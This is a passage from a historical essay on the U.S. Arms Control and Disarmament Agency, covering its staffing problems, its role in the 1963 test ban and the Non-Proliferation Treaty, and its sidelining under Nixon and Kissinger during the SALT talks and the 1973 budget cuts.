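Permanent civil servants could be bolder, and they remembered what negotiators had tried before. The Stimson Center's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1992) doubted that the Chemical Weapons Convention would have been ready to sign without ACDA's "prodding, technical expertise, and institutional memory". Much of that memory must have depended on individuals, because the agency had no central filing system and each office, according to the National Archives, kept its own records. In 1982 ACDA also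 lent most of its library to George Washington University and made the librarian's assistant a secretary.

Technical expertise was also expensive to maintain. ACDA designed a system to monitor nuclear plants remotely and had spent more than $4 million on it by the end of 1982, but GAO found that the agency lacked the staff to develop it in-house. The project was as much as two to three years behind schedule.

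Goodby, who admires the agency, concedes that "career development is a problem in a small agency with a limited mandate". GAO's *Arms Control and Disarmament Agency* (1990) found that ACDA had not set up formal training or promotion programmes for its career employees. A physicist who joined at 30 might be the government's best judge of seismic evidence at 40 and find only two or three more senior jobs in her field. The president filled the seven top posts, subject to Senate confirmation. State, Defense or the Department of Energy could offer her a larger staff and a promotion.

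The agency's senior officials didn't stay long either. When the auditors visited in 1983, only one official in the director's office had been there for two years, and he soon left. The specialists kept having to explain the same problems to new superiors.

ACDA's mix of permanent and borrowed staff was sensible, because neither group could have done the other's work. A career path across several departments might have kept more specialists in the field, but their promotions would then have depended on the departments that ACDA existed to challenge.

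### A new profession or a lost monopoly

Shortly before the 1999 merger, the acting under secretary of state for arms control told reporters that ACDA had "spawned several generations of arms control professionals". He said they worked in the State Department, the Defense Department, the intelligence agencies and non-governmental organisations (*Absorption of ACDA Into State Department*, Disarmament Diplomacy, 1999). Matthew Bunn likewise calls ACDA an "incubator of talent" where many older American experts began their careers.

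Former staff disagreed about whether the agency should survive. Krepon, who co-wrote the Stimson Center's assessment, wanted to revive it. John Tierney, who worked at the agency from 1981 to 1993, called for its closure after moving to the conservative Heritage Foundation. In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, he argued that its expertise "could be put to better use if ACDA were eliminated".

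Other departments built their own arms control offices, partly, as Goodby says, to compete with ACDA's influence. By the late 1960s at least four parts of the Pentagon worked on arms control, including the Joint Chiefs and the office for systems analysis. State gave arms control work to its Politico-Military Bureau. The Heritage Foundation's *The State Department and Arms Control* later counted at least ten departments and agencies active in the field.

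Goodby counts this as an achievement, because a small agency is useful if it makes larger ones take its subject seriously. The Stimson Center saw the harm to ACDA, which by 1992 had lost experienced staff, often to posts elsewhere in the executive branch, and had lost its advantage in expertise in most areas.

Both are right about what happened, but more was lost than Goodby allows. If a verification expert moves from ACDA to the Pentagon, the government keeps the expertise, but ACDA is less able to dispute the Pentagon's estimates, and the expert works for a department with other priorities. ACDA's sense of purpose did not spread as far as its experts did. In 1992 the Stimson Center still found that other agencies had weak records on non-proliferation and on implementing treaties. The case for ACDA as a training ground also rests on the testimony of people who worked there, without figures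 for how many of its staff went where.

ACDA did keep its lead in multilateral diplomacy, chemical disarmament and nuclear non-proliferation. It planned to spend about 65 per cent of its outside research money on non-proliferation in fiscal year 1980.

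## Turning expertise into treaties: the test ban and the non-proliferation treaty

ACDA's former officials give it a large share of the credit for the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963 and the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968. Goodby thinks that without ACDA, the main decisions on the test ban would probably have waited for a second Kennedy term. Graham told the Senate that without an independent ACDA, the NPT "might never have come into being".

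These are claims about what would have happened without the agency, and an agency can work hard on a treaty that others would have obtained anyway. The best test is to follow each treaty from draft to signature and see which steps depended on ACDA.

### What each department wanted

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had first tried to negotiate a comprehensive ban on all tests, but they disagreed about how to verify the ban on underground ones. According to the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Comprehensive Test Ban*, a chapter of its internal history, American officials did not think seismic signals were enough and wanted to inspect some sites on Soviet territory every year. The Soviet government replied that each country's own instruments were enough.

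A limited ban would avoid the argument by leaving out underground tests, since the two sides could detect tests in the air, in space and under water from a distance. But it would also let other countries develop a bomb through underground tests, and Kennedy wanted a test ban mainly to slow the spread of nuclear weapons. In July 1962 his defense secretary, Robert McNamara, estimated that 16 more countries could join the four nuclear powers within ten years.

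Goodby's account and the minutes of the meetings show what the other departments preferred in 1962 and 1963:

| Department | What its leaders wanted |
|---|---|
| State | Dean Rusk, the secretary, hoped for a declaration by the four nuclear powers that they would not pass on weapons or technology. Llewellyn Thompson, his chief Soviet adviser, wanted broad talks with the Soviet leaders. The European specialists wanted a shared NATO nuclear force. |
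| Defense | McNamara supported a comprehensive ban. |
| Joint Chiefs of Staff | By April 1963 they opposed any treaty that did not let the United States keep testing below a certain size. |
| Atomic Energy Commission | It wanted to continue underground tests, and to keep the right to use nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes. |
| CIA | It doubted that anyone could verify a comprehensive ban, and its director, John McCone, expected Moscow to refuse a limited one. |

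Only ACDA made the test ban its first priority. McNamara agreed with the aim, but he had a department to run, and his military leaders disagreed with him.

### Two drafts for Geneva, summer 1962

ACDA drafted a comprehensive treaty and a limited one at the same time. Alan Neidle, an ACDA lawyer, wrote most of the limited text. The British ambassador, David Ormsby-Gore, had asked Foster not to present Britain with a finished text. On 4 July 1962 Goodby gave Peter Wilkinson at the British embassy a preliminary version, which Wilkinson sent to London the same day. British officials thought the Soviet Union would accept a limited ban only if it was very simple, and the draft became simpler as the departments bargained over it.

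The Committee of Principals, the heads of the departments concerned with arms control, discussed both treaties on 26 July. According to *Memorandum for the Record Prepared by McCone, July 26*, nobody there would accept a comprehensive ban without inspections. McNamara thought the Soviet Union might secretly conduct tests of up to about 14 kilotons, close to the size of the Hiroshima bomb. Glenn Seaborg, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, said great developments were possible below that level, including small battlefield weapons.

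Rusk then suggested that the United States begin with a ban on tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which needed no inspectors, and keep working for a comprehensive treaty. McCone objected that Eisenhower had already tried this. The next day, McCone read the National Security Council a letter that Eisenhower had sent to Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, on 13 April 1959, and called Rusk's proposal "almost identical", according to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of NSC Meeting, July 27*.

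McCone was right that the idea was old, but ACDA turned it into a treaty text and got the other departments to approve it. The meetings also show that State was not obstructing the limited ban at this stage, since its secretary was arguing for it in front of the president.

On 30 July Foster urged Kennedy to propose a treaty banning only atmospheric tests. Arthur Dean, the American negotiator in Geneva, wanted a comprehensive treaty because the neutral countries expected one. He also predicted that the Russians would reject an atmospheric ban because they knew the United States was far ahead in underground testing. McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security adviser, warned that a comprehensive text would upset senators. These exchanges appear in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Meeting With President Kennedy*. Goodby remembers Foster as initially less interested in a limited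 ban, so either Foster had changed his mind by the end of July or he was making a tactical argument.

On 27 August the American and British delegations presented two draft treaties, one for a comprehensive test ban and one for a limited ban. Kennedy and Macmillan declared that they would accept either, though they preferred the comprehensive treaty. ACDA had worked out these tactics with the British, who believed that the limited ban would look like a serious offer only if the public and the Soviet government thought a full ban was possible. The Soviet delegation immediately rejected both drafts.

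The Committee of Principals had spent most of the summer on the inspection rules in the comprehensive draft, but the limited draft, in Goodby's words, "sailed through without much discussion". Hardly anyone expected Moscow to accept it, so the departments had little reason to fight over it.

### The letter to Khrushchev, spring 1963

After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy offering two or three inspections a year. He believed an American negotiator had privately said that three would be enough. Kennedy thought the Senate would never accept so few after his government had recently asked for 20. At talks in New York in January, Foster and Ormsby-Gore hinted at a lower figure and tried to discuss how inspections would work, but the Soviet side would discuss only the number. The talks collapsed, and Khrushchev felt the Americans had rejected an offer made in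 good faith.

Macmillan made the next move on 16 March, when he sent Kennedy a 13-page letter, ten pages of it on the test ban negotiations, according to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the letter. He raised the possibility of sending special emissaries to Khrushchev, an idea Ormsby-Gore had suggested five days earlier. Thompson told Rusk that he was "suspicious" of the initiative and that Khrushchev was too preoccupied with China to think seriously about a test ban. Kennedy's reply of 28 March, which Ormsby-Gore called a "disappointing document", largely followed Thompson's advice.

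In Goodby's telling, this was a victory for State over the supporters of a test ban, who regretted the letter. But according to the editors' notes to Kennedy's *Message From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan*, ACDA's own director, Foster, had sent Bundy an identical draft the day before, after Rusk approved it. Foster may only have been passing on a text that he could not change.

Macmillan tried again on 3 April with his own draft of a joint letter to Khrushchev. On 10 April Foster sent Bundy a different draft, which Goodby had written. It hardly mentioned a summit meeting and kept the test ban separate from non-proliferation. It also took up a suggestion by the neutral countries for a quota of inspections covering several years, which might have helped two governments that could not agree on an annual number. With a quota of 25 over five years, for instance, inspectors could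 make ten visits in a year with many suspicious tremors and none in a quiet year.

Kennedy telephoned Macmillan the next day. Goodby writes that the president used ACDA's draft to weaken the passage about a summit. But the Office of the Historian's *Notes on Telephone Conversation between Rusk and Bundy, April 11* show that Bundy told Rusk that same day that the president had not yet seen the proposed reply to Macmillan, though he "didn't mind" the letter to Khrushchev. Bundy and Rusk then took over much of the redrafting. The notes to Kennedy's *Telegram From President Kennedy to Prime Minister Macmillan* show that Bundy wrote the final paragraph on a summit and Rusk approved it.

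The joint letter of 15 April appears in the Office of the Historian's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963). A comparison with ACDA's draft gives a fair measure of the agency's influence:

- The quota over several years stayed in.
- A summit remained possible, but only to complete an agreement that was already close.
- Non-proliferation came back as a subject for early talks, because Rusk had just discussed it with the French and the Soviet ambassador.
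- The most important sentence offered to send "very senior representatives" to Moscow with power to speak for both leaders, which was Ormsby-Gore's idea.

The telegram lists Goodby as its drafter, but by then the president, the prime minister, Bundy and Rusk had all worked on the text. ACDA had supplied useful material for a letter that Macmillan started and Kennedy decided to send.

Two days later the Committee of Principals met again. According to McCone's minutes, published as the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963), General Maxwell Taylor said the Joint Chiefs opposed the latest comprehensive draft. McNamara supported a ban, and Rusk "appeared somewhat lukewarm". Seaborg asked for five or six peaceful explosions a year, without the United States having to reveal their designs. Rusk suspected that a treaty could not be reached and urged the Pentagon and the Atomic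 Energy Commission to prepare new tests more energetically. Kennedy had just offered Khrushchev a serious negotiation, but most of his senior officials either doubted it would work or did not say what they thought.

### Why a finished text mattered

Khrushchev accepted the emissaries on 8 May, in a letter full of complaints. On 2 July, in East Berlin, he said for the first time that Moscow could accept a ban that left out underground tests, even without a moratorium on them. The American delegation, under Averell Harriman, was due in Moscow on 15 July.

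The National Security Council met for half an hour on 9 July to settle Harriman's instructions. The meeting's file, in the JFK Library's *National Security Council meetings, 1963* (1963), contains a draft treaty and papers dating back to 27 August 1962, the day of the Geneva offer. Taylor reported that the chiefs, as individuals, thought the limited ban was against the national interest. He asked for a review of the treaty in light of the past year's developments. McNamara opposed a review, and Rusk said the time for one had passed.

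They could say this because the chiefs had supported the same limited treaty in August 1962. If ACDA had not obtained that approval when the treaty looked like a gesture, the departments would have first examined it in July 1963, when it was about to become law. The chiefs could then have asked for weeks of study while Harriman waited.

The talks ended on 25 July with a treaty based on the 1962 text. Having that text probably saved less in drafting time than in other ways, since the treaty is short and good lawyers could have written one quickly. Khrushchev had also brought his own draft. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* on the talks describes Khrushchev agreeing to drop France as an original signatory, and Harriman concluding that Khrushchev would sign without the non-aggression pact he also wanted.

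ACDA was less prominent in these last days. Foster was still advising the president, as Bromley Smith's *Memorandum of Conference with President Kennedy, July 18* records. But on 21 July Rusk, McNamara, Bundy, McCone and two deputies met to discuss how Congress would react, and the attendance list in the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963) includes nobody from ACDA.

On 12 August the Joint Chiefs issued a statement that noted their concerns but supported ratification, according to the summary in the Office of the Historian's *August 1963*. Kennedy could evidently win their support once he had a signed treaty. ACDA's early work therefore probably did more to prevent a delay than to prevent a military veto, though a delay might have been enough to lose the treaty if Khrushchev had changed his mind again.

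### Rival explanations for the test ban

Goodby himself names several other causes. He says the missile crisis is generally thought to be the main reason for Khrushchev's renewed interest in a test ban. The crisis explains Khrushchev's letter of December 1962 well, but that letter concerned a comprehensive ban and led to the failure in New York. The crisis does not explain why he accepted a limited ban seven months later.

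The Soviet quarrel with China fits that date better. The quarrel was reaching its peak in July 1963, and Khrushchev arranged for the test ban talks to begin after he had met a Chinese delegation. Thompson had used the same quarrel to argue that Khrushchev would be too busy for a test ban. Soviet scientists were also pressing Khrushchev to agree, and neither the quarrel nor their pressure depended on ACDA.

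On the Western side, Macmillan has the best claim to credit. He reopened the correspondence in March, refused to accept a discouraging answer and proposed sending emissaries. Goodby says the key decisions might have slipped to a second term without British pressure, just as they might have without ACDA.

Kennedy also had his own reasons to send someone to Moscow. In the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Conversation*, he told Rusk that Khrushchev felt the Americans were treating him with contempt, and repeatedly suggested sending his brother Robert. On 11 April Kennedy wrote separately to Khrushchev about sending a personal representative for broader talks, a mission that Rusk and Thompson favoured. Without ACDA, an American envoy might still have gone to Moscow that summer, but the test ban might have been one item on a long agenda. Khrushchev received both proposals and chose to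 discuss the test ban first.

These explanations are partly compatible because they cover different steps. Soviet motives explain why Khrushchev would sign. Macmillan's and Kennedy's efforts explain how the negotiators came to meet, and ACDA's work helps explain why they had an approved text and why the test ban remained one of Kennedy's priorities. Goodby's claim that a treaty in 1963 would have been unlikely without ACDA is plausible, but the documents do not prove it. They better support the narrower claim that the agency made the treaty quicker to conclude and harder for its American opponents to delay.

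Archival records could settle more of the question. Soviet records from April to July 1963 might show whether the American drafts affected Khrushchev's choice or whether he made it because of China. British and State Department files might contain another draft of a limited treaty from the summer of 1962. If they do, someone else could have supplied the text, and ACDA was easier to replace than Goodby believes. Kennedy's copies of the April drafts would also help if he marked them.

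The closest comparison is Eisenhower's 1959 offer of a limited test ban. He made it without an arms control agency, and it failed because the Soviet Union refused. An agency could not have changed the Soviet position, but it could keep a proposal ready in case that position changed.

### The non-proliferation treaty and the NATO fleet

The non-proliferation treaty brought ACDA into more direct conflict with the State Department. Since the early 1960s, State's European specialists had been promoting the Multilateral Force (MLF), a fleet of ships with nuclear missiles that NATO allies would own and crew together. The United States would keep a veto over firing the missiles.

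Supporters of the fleet thought it would slow the spread of nuclear weapons. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department told Kennedy in July 1962 that the pressure for nuclear weapons in Germany and Italy was very great, and that a multilateral NATO force might deal with it. If West Germany had a share in a NATO force, its leaders would find it easier to do without a German bomb. The two departments therefore disagreed about how to prevent proliferation, and State's officials had a serious answer of their own.

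Soviet leaders saw the fleet as a way to give West Germany nuclear weapons. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, complained about it to Rusk in July 1962, and Rusk came away believing he had reassured Gromyko. The Soviets kept objecting, however, and this made a treaty very hard to write. The central promise of a non-proliferation treaty is that nuclear powers will not hand their weapons to anyone else. While the veto lasted, American officials could say that letting Bonn own part of the fleet did not mean handing it weapons. But some of them hoped that a united Europe might one day control the fleet on its own, and Moscow wanted a treaty that would forbid this.

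By 1964 ACDA officials were arguing that American support for the MLF was blocking the NPT. Thompson answered in a memo to Rusk on 25 August. As Goodby summarises it, he argued that a promise to Moscow never to give the MLF control over nuclear use "would damage important U.S. interests", mainly in Germany. This was the conflict Graham describes between arms control and good relations with allies. ACDA wanted to give up the European option for a worldwide treaty, while State Department officials feared that Germany would feel betrayed and that the treaty might never come.

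President Lyndon Johnson moved towards ACDA's view in stages. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, which made stopping the spread of nuclear weapons more urgent. The new British government was resisting the MLF and Congress had little enthusiasm for it, and in December Johnson stopped pressing the allies to join. In January 1965 a committee under Roswell Gilpatric, a former deputy secretary of defense, advised him to put non-proliferation first, but he did not adopt its report as policy.

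Foster made the case publicly that July in the journal *Foreign Affairs*, accepting that a treaty might cause some strain in the alliance. The draft that the United States submitted in August 1965 still left room for a jointly owned force, and the Soviet Union rejected it. In May 1966 the Senate voted 84 to 0 for a resolution by John Pastore, a Democrat from Rhode Island, supporting efforts to reach a treaty.

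That autumn Johnson let his negotiators accept wording that barred nuclear powers from transferring weapons to any recipient, which ruled out the fleet. Rusk worked out the main compromise with Gromyko, while Foster, George Bunn and others from ACDA negotiated the language with their Soviet counterparts.

Graham's claim that ACDA "almost single-handedly" advocated the treaty inside the executive branch fits the 1964 dispute better than the treaty's whole history. Goodby traces the NPT back to Rusk's own interest in a non-proliferation agreement, which he was already pursuing in 1963. By the time Johnson accepted the Soviet condition, the MLF had been losing support among the allies for nearly two years, so giving it up was less of a sacrifice.

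ACDA kept arguing for the alternative while State preferred the fleet, and no other department had as strong a reason to do so. But the president changed his position after the allies, the Senate and China had changed his options. To show that ACDA's arguments were decisive, a historian would need to know what Johnson read and heard in the months before he accepted the new wording, and whether he would have accepted it from Rusk alone.

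### How far to trust the insiders

Most accounts of ACDA's part in these treaties come from people who worked there, including Goodby and Graham. George Bunn helped negotiate the NPT and later wrote about it in *Arms Control by Committee* (1992). These insiders know which office drafted a paper and why, but they remember their own papers better than those that reached the president from elsewhere.

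Goodby does more than most to correct for this. He searched British and American archives, and he says that ACDA did not make progress on the test ban alone. He credits Captain Edward Kline, a naval officer in the Pentagon, with "indispensable" work in winning the support of the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs. If ACDA needed Kline to persuade the military, it owed part of its success to people whose own departments were officially doubtful.

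The published minutes are a useful check, but they are not neutral either. McCone, who wrote many of the records of the test ban meetings, was a sceptic. In February 1963 he prepared a rebuttal of an ACDA paper on the test ban, which the editors list in a note to the Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record, February 19* (1963). The evidence is strong where McCone and Goodby agree, as they do on the Joint Chiefs' opposition in April 1963, but claims that only one of them reports deserve more caution.

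The main outside study of the agency as a whole is Duncan Clarke's *Politics of Arms Control* (1979), a book on its role and effectiveness that Esterline (1980) reviewed for political scientists. Goodby himself refers readers to it for an assessment of ACDA at the end of its second decade. Clarke wrote long before the 1990s fight over abolishing the agency gave former officials a reason to stress its achievements. Hal Brands's article *Progress Unseen* (2006) also gives an outside view of the NPT, treating it as part of Johnson's wider arms control policy and of the origins of détente.

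### A working method

Even on a cautious reading, the two cases show how a small agency like ACDA could influence policy by preparing proposals before anyone in power needed them. The limited test ban is the clearest example, but the atmospheric moratorium in Kennedy's speech of 10 June 1963 followed the same course. Foster had recommended a halt to atmospheric tests in two letters, in September and December 1962, which took ACDA very little effort. Bundy's deputy, Carl Kaysen, sounded out the Atomic Energy Commission and other agencies, which agreed, with conditions. The idea was put aside when Khrushchev wrote about a comprehensive ban, and Kennedy picked it up six months later.

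The British gave ACDA another route to the president. Ormsby-Gore was a personal friend of Kennedy's, and Macmillan could telephone Kennedy, which Foster's staff could not do. Working with the British was also risky because they had other aims. Macmillan wanted a summit, and ACDA's draft of 10 April tried to remove the proposal for one. State Department officials suspected Macmillan of playing to British voters, which gave them another reason to distrust proposals from London.

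The drafts and the British connection could not replace a president who already wanted an agreement. Kennedy leaned towards a test ban before ACDA existed, so Foster's people had to give him the means to act and keep other projects from crowding out the ban. Johnson was slower to choose between the NPT and the NATO fleet, and ACDA had to wait about two years for his decision.

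## Working under presidents and directors who doubted the mission, 1969 to 1992

Lyndon Johnson was slow to take ACDA's side on the non-proliferation treaty, but he let its officials negotiate the text. Richard Nixon, who succeeded him in January 1969, also wanted agreements with Moscow, but he did not trust ACDA's director to make them. Nine directors served under five presidents between then and January 1993. Congress amended the 1961 Act many times in those years but hardly changed the director's powers. Changes in the law therefore cannot explain why one director led the strategic arms talks in 1970, while in 1974 his successor's staff wrote papers for talks that other people led.

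Duncan Clarke, who later wrote the main outside study of the agency, wrote in the Foreign Service Journal (1975) that ACDA's freedom depended on each secretary of state's "inclination and style", because the Act put the director under the secretary. The Act also made the director the president's principal adviser on arms control, but Clarke wrote that no president had treated him as one. Kennedy and Johnson relied on Robert McNamara, and Nixon and Gerald Ford on Henry Kissinger.

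| President | Director | Standing with the president and secretary of state | Role in negotiations | Staff | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nixon, first term | Gerard Smith, 1969–73 | Nixon distrusted him; William Rogers, the secretary, gave him a free hand | Led the strategic arms talks | 156 permanent staff and 79 places for staff on loan in 1969 | ABM Treaty and Interim Agreement, 1972 |
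| Nixon, second term, and Ford | Fred Iklé, 1973–77 | Kissinger, secretary from 1973, controlled the agency closely | Supported the strategic talks; led on multilateral talks in Geneva | 156 permanent staff and 35 places on loan in 1974 | Partial recovery from the 1973 cuts |
| Carter | Paul Warnke, 1977–78; George Seignious, 1978–80; Ralph Earle, 1980–81 | Warnke was close to Cyrus Vance, the secretary | Warnke led the strategic talks | 199 permanent staff and 52 places on loan in 1979 | Second strategic arms treaty, signed in 1979, which the Senate never approved |
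| Reagan | Eugene Rostow, 1981–83; Kenneth Adelman, 1983–87; William Burns, 1988–89 | The secretary had his own senior arms control adviser | Mostly technical support | 146 permanent staff in September 1983 | Treaty on intermediate-range missiles, 1987, with State in the lead |
| George H. W. Bush | Ronald Lehman, 1989–93 | On the edge of the group that made decisions | Led the staff work on chemical weapons | Fewer than 200 permanent staff in 1989 | Chemical Weapons Convention ready to sign by the end of 1992 |

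### What Gerard Smith did not know

In March 1969 the White House gave ACDA the main responsibility for preparing the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT). The agency lost it within three months because, according to Clarke, the Pentagon refused to concede first place to "arms controllers". Smith still headed the delegation when the talks opened in Helsinki that November, and Rogers supported him. But Smith never had an extended private discussion with Nixon while he was director.

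By the end of 1970 the negotiators were stuck. The Soviet side wanted a treaty on missile defences alone. Nixon and Kissinger, then his national security adviser, also wanted limits on Soviet offensive missiles, and the American plan to build defences was their best leverage. *Nixon and Arms Control*, Garrity and Mahan's study of Nixon's secret tapes, traces the compromise to a meeting at the Soviet embassy on 9 January 1971. Kissinger told the ambassador, Anatoly Dobrynin, that the United States would accept a treaty on defences if Moscow stopped building new intercontinental missile launchers while the two sides negotiated formal limits. In February Dobrynin confirmed that his government agreed in principle.

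Smith, Rogers and the secretary of defense, Melvin Laird, did not know about these conversations. Nixon and Kissinger blamed the departments for leaks and expected officials who favoured compromise to give too much away. Nixon also wanted the credit. He often talked about how much Kennedy had gained politically from the 1963 test ban, and feared that Rogers and Smith would deprive him of a similar success.

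Smith was still negotiating in Vienna when, at a dinner on 4 May, his Soviet counterpart, Vladimir Semenov, linked a treaty on defences to restraint on offensive missiles. The following Sunday the two men discussed the idea for five hours on a boat trip. Smith reported it to Washington as a new Soviet proposal, but it was very close to what Kissinger had secretly offered Dobrynin, who had not yet given a final answer.

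Kissinger telephoned Dobrynin on 11 May in some alarm, according to a transcript published by the Office of the Historian. The US government now expected to send Smith a formal reply to give Semenov. Kissinger could not tell his colleagues that they had misunderstood the Soviet position because, he said, "no one knows I have talked with you". Dobrynin insisted that Semenov had no authority to propose anything. Smith could not tell whether Semenov had made a concession, spoken out of turn or given him an answer meant for someone else.

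Smith learned the truth over breakfast on 19 May, the day before the two governments announced the deal. His own record, the State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*, shows him taking it calmly. He told Kissinger that he cared about the product rather than the process, and that he thought the product was good. But he saw at once that the drafting was loose. The announcement also weakened the American bargaining position by assuming that the two sides would reach an agreement on defences. Kissinger promised to try to fix one passage but said he could change nothing else. Smith replied that he could take no responsibility for the wording.

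The same thing happened at the end of the negotiations. On 25 May 1972, while he and Nixon were in Moscow to conclude the agreements, Kissinger telephoned Smith in Helsinki for advice about replacing old missile launchers. In *Backchannel Message From the Head of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks Delegation*, Smith (1972) answered that he was not "sufficiently clued in" to the Moscow exchanges to give categorical advice. He did not understand why the Soviet position had apparently changed since that morning. He recommended only that the president hold to the existing American position for the night.

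There is a good case for the private channel. State Department historians call it "key to making progress" on the hardest questions between the two governments, including strategic arms. Kissinger, in *Foreword to Soviet-American Relations*, lists the May 1971 understanding among its achievements, though he is defending his own method. But Smith complained in his memoirs of a "random process of high-level and somewhat erratic participation" by Nixon and Kissinger, as quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Gerard C. Smith*.

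The secrecy may well have helped to break the deadlock, since a proposal that went through the interagency process would probably have leaked. It is harder to justify keeping Smith, the chief negotiator, uninformed until the text was nearly final, because he found two faults in it over one breakfast and could have found them in April.

### ACDA's advice on multiple warheads

Smith also lost the argument over MIRVs, the multiple warheads that make a first strike more tempting. In the summer of 1969 the United States was still testing them. A test ban looked like the best chance to stop them, because each side could watch the other's missile flights from a distance. Once the missiles were in their silos, a satellite could count the missiles but not their warheads.

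In June 1969, Smith objected when other officials in a White House committee proposed as a principle that arms control should not restrict technology, according to the State Department's *Minutes of a Review Group Meeting*. ACDA could hardly accept a principle that would rule out limits on MIRVs before anyone had discussed them with the Soviet Union.

Nixon himself raised the idea of a pause that month. According to the State Department's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, he asked General Earle Wheeler, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, "Why not stop testing for a year? Would it bother you?" Wheeler said it would. The notes of the military briefing list "targeting limitations" as the objection to a ban. American forces could hit fewer targets if each missile carried only one warhead.

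Smith then proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both suspend tests of multiple warheads, provided the Soviet Union also started no new launchers for land-based and submarine missiles. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Wheeler)* summarises the proposal, which Kissinger had sent to Laird on 22 July. The Americans were ahead in multiple warheads and the Soviet Union was adding missiles rapidly, so each government would have given up the programme that most worried the other.

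Nixon and Kissinger did not pursue a MIRV ban. Miller (1984), in *Politics over Promise*, attributes this at least partly to Laird and the Joint Chiefs, because winning their support would have required too much of the White House. In his memoirs, Kissinger blames the Soviet side for preventing serious discussion. Smith concluded that "we had not been willing seriously to negotiate for a MIRV ban", largely because the American military had no interest in one. The minutes support Miller and Smith, since Wheeler was objecting in June 1969, before the talks opened in November. Moscow might still have refused a ban. A historian's working paper, *Diverting the Arms Race*, calls the outcome Nixon's and Kissinger's "MIRV mistake".

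At breakfast in May 1971, Kissinger described the secret bargain to Smith, who asked whether the freeze would leave out Minuteman III, the new American missile with multiple warheads. Kissinger said it would. Smith said this would limit Soviet offensive programmes but not American ones, and implied that it would be quite a trick.

ACDA's founders intended it to give the president advice that the Pentagon would not. It did so, and became less welcome as a result. Krepon writes that its warnings about MIRVs and missile defences annoyed Nixon and Kissinger. While Laird was defence secretary, people accused ACDA of disloyalty "to the team". It stopped publishing *World Military Expenditures* after 1971 because Laird feared that a factual comparison of American and Soviet spending would hurt his budget in Congress. Publication resumed only under Ford.

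### The cuts of 1973

Senator Henry Jackson, a Democrat from Washington and a hardliner on defence, attacked the Interim Agreement because it allowed the Soviet Union more missile launchers than the United States. After Nixon's re-election in November 1972, the White House turned against the agency, whose director had led the talks.

The fullest report from the time is by Luther Carter (1973), in *Arms Control Agency*, a news article in the journal *Science*. He described these changes:

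- The White House gave the leadership of the next round of strategic talks to U. Alexis Johnson, a career diplomat.
- The agency's budget was to fall from $10 million to $6.6 million, and its spending on outside research from $2 million to $500,000.
- The White House asked for the resignation of every member of the General Advisory Committee, including John McCloy, William Foster and Dean Rusk.
- It forced out much of the senior staff, among them Spurgeon Keeny, the head of science and technology, who had worked on arms control since 1958.

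Graham puts the budget cut at 30 per cent. The Christian Science Monitor's *25 years in arms control's bureaucratic trenches* (1986) puts it at a third and says 20 per cent of the employees lost their jobs. GAO's later figure for the 1974 budget implies a smaller fall than Luther Carter expected, so some of the money may have been restored. Two thirds of the posts lost between 1973 and 1974 were for staff on loan, who knew how the larger departments worked.

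Nixon's press secretary, Ron Ziegler, said ACDA would be "a research and staffing agency", while the administration was cutting the agency's outside research by three quarters. Foster told Luther Carter he was "horrified" and said, "I think they are trying to abolish it, by indirection." Carter thought the cuts were dangerous because ACDA needed to check other departments' science. A Pentagon research office had already tried to obscure advances in telling earthquakes from underground explosions, because those advances strengthened the case for a wider test ban.

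Jackson took ACDA out of the negotiations because he believed it had a selfish bureaucratic interest in agreements. An agency that measures its success in treaties may indeed accept a poor one, and any body with a single mission runs a similar risk. But this was a weak explanation of what had gone wrong in 1972. Kissinger had settled the outline of the freeze with Dobrynin without Smith's knowledge, and ACDA had wanted to limit the multiple warheads that the Interim Agreement did not restrict. ACDA officials then defended the agreement loyally and, as Krepon recalls, took the criticism for its loopholes.

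The new director, Fred Iklé, came from the RAND Corporation, and the White House consulted Jackson before nominating him. Iklé had just published an article questioning whether nuclear deterrence could last until the end of the century. He argued that the theory assumed leaders who might be foolish enough to trust an untested plan for a surprise attack would be rational enough to fear retaliation. He also rejected the "dogma" that deterrence required threatening mass killing, and seemed to prefer aiming at military, transport and industrial targets. Luther Carter noted that missiles accurate enough to hit such targets could look to Moscow like preparation for a first strike, the danger arms control theorists most wanted to avoid.

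Other appointments followed the same pattern. John Lehman came from Kissinger's staff to be Iklé's deputy. Recently retired military officers took over two of the four bureaus, and a brigadier general became second in command of another. Some of these people surely knew a great deal about weapons, but Clarke reports a worry that ACDA, in trying to look respectable, had "gone too far in shedding its essence".

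Congress had created ACDA and could restore its funding and hold hearings, but it could not make Nixon listen to Iklé. Luther Carter concluded that if a president was determined to keep the agency out of negotiations, there was probably nothing Congress could do.

### Iklé's partial recovery

In February 1974, after Kissinger had become secretary of state in 1973, Iklé told an official commission on the organisation of foreign policy that ACDA's role had "become diluted to a significant extent". The president and the secretary looked to their own staffs for advice on arms control, and to ACDA for research and analysis. An ACDA official told Clarke that the agency either served Kissinger or lost any chance of influence. Even some conservatives in Congress feared that Kissinger's tight control would keep different views from reaching senior officials.

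Still, Graham says that Iklé "effectively restored the agency in the middle 1970s". Congress held its first comprehensive review of ACDA in 1974, and the following year it gave the agency the lead on arms control impact statements. The permanent staff also grew again, though partly under President Jimmy Carter. "Restored" is too strong for the period Clarke was describing, when Kissinger still decided what ACDA could do. But Iklé, though sceptical, did rebuild some of what a hostile White House had taken away. Graham says this was possible because the agency's legal structure had survived the cuts.

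Iklé also had to deal with the agency's reputation. Every director insisted that he was in the national security business, and one deputy director told Clarke that he would never call himself an "arms controller". They had reason to be careful. When an ACDA officer briefed a senator on the test ban in 1963, the senator told him that he was probably committing treason without realising it. But this caution made ACDA hesitate to approach supporters in the wider arms control community, who might have helped it in a crisis.

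### Paul Warnke and the price of access

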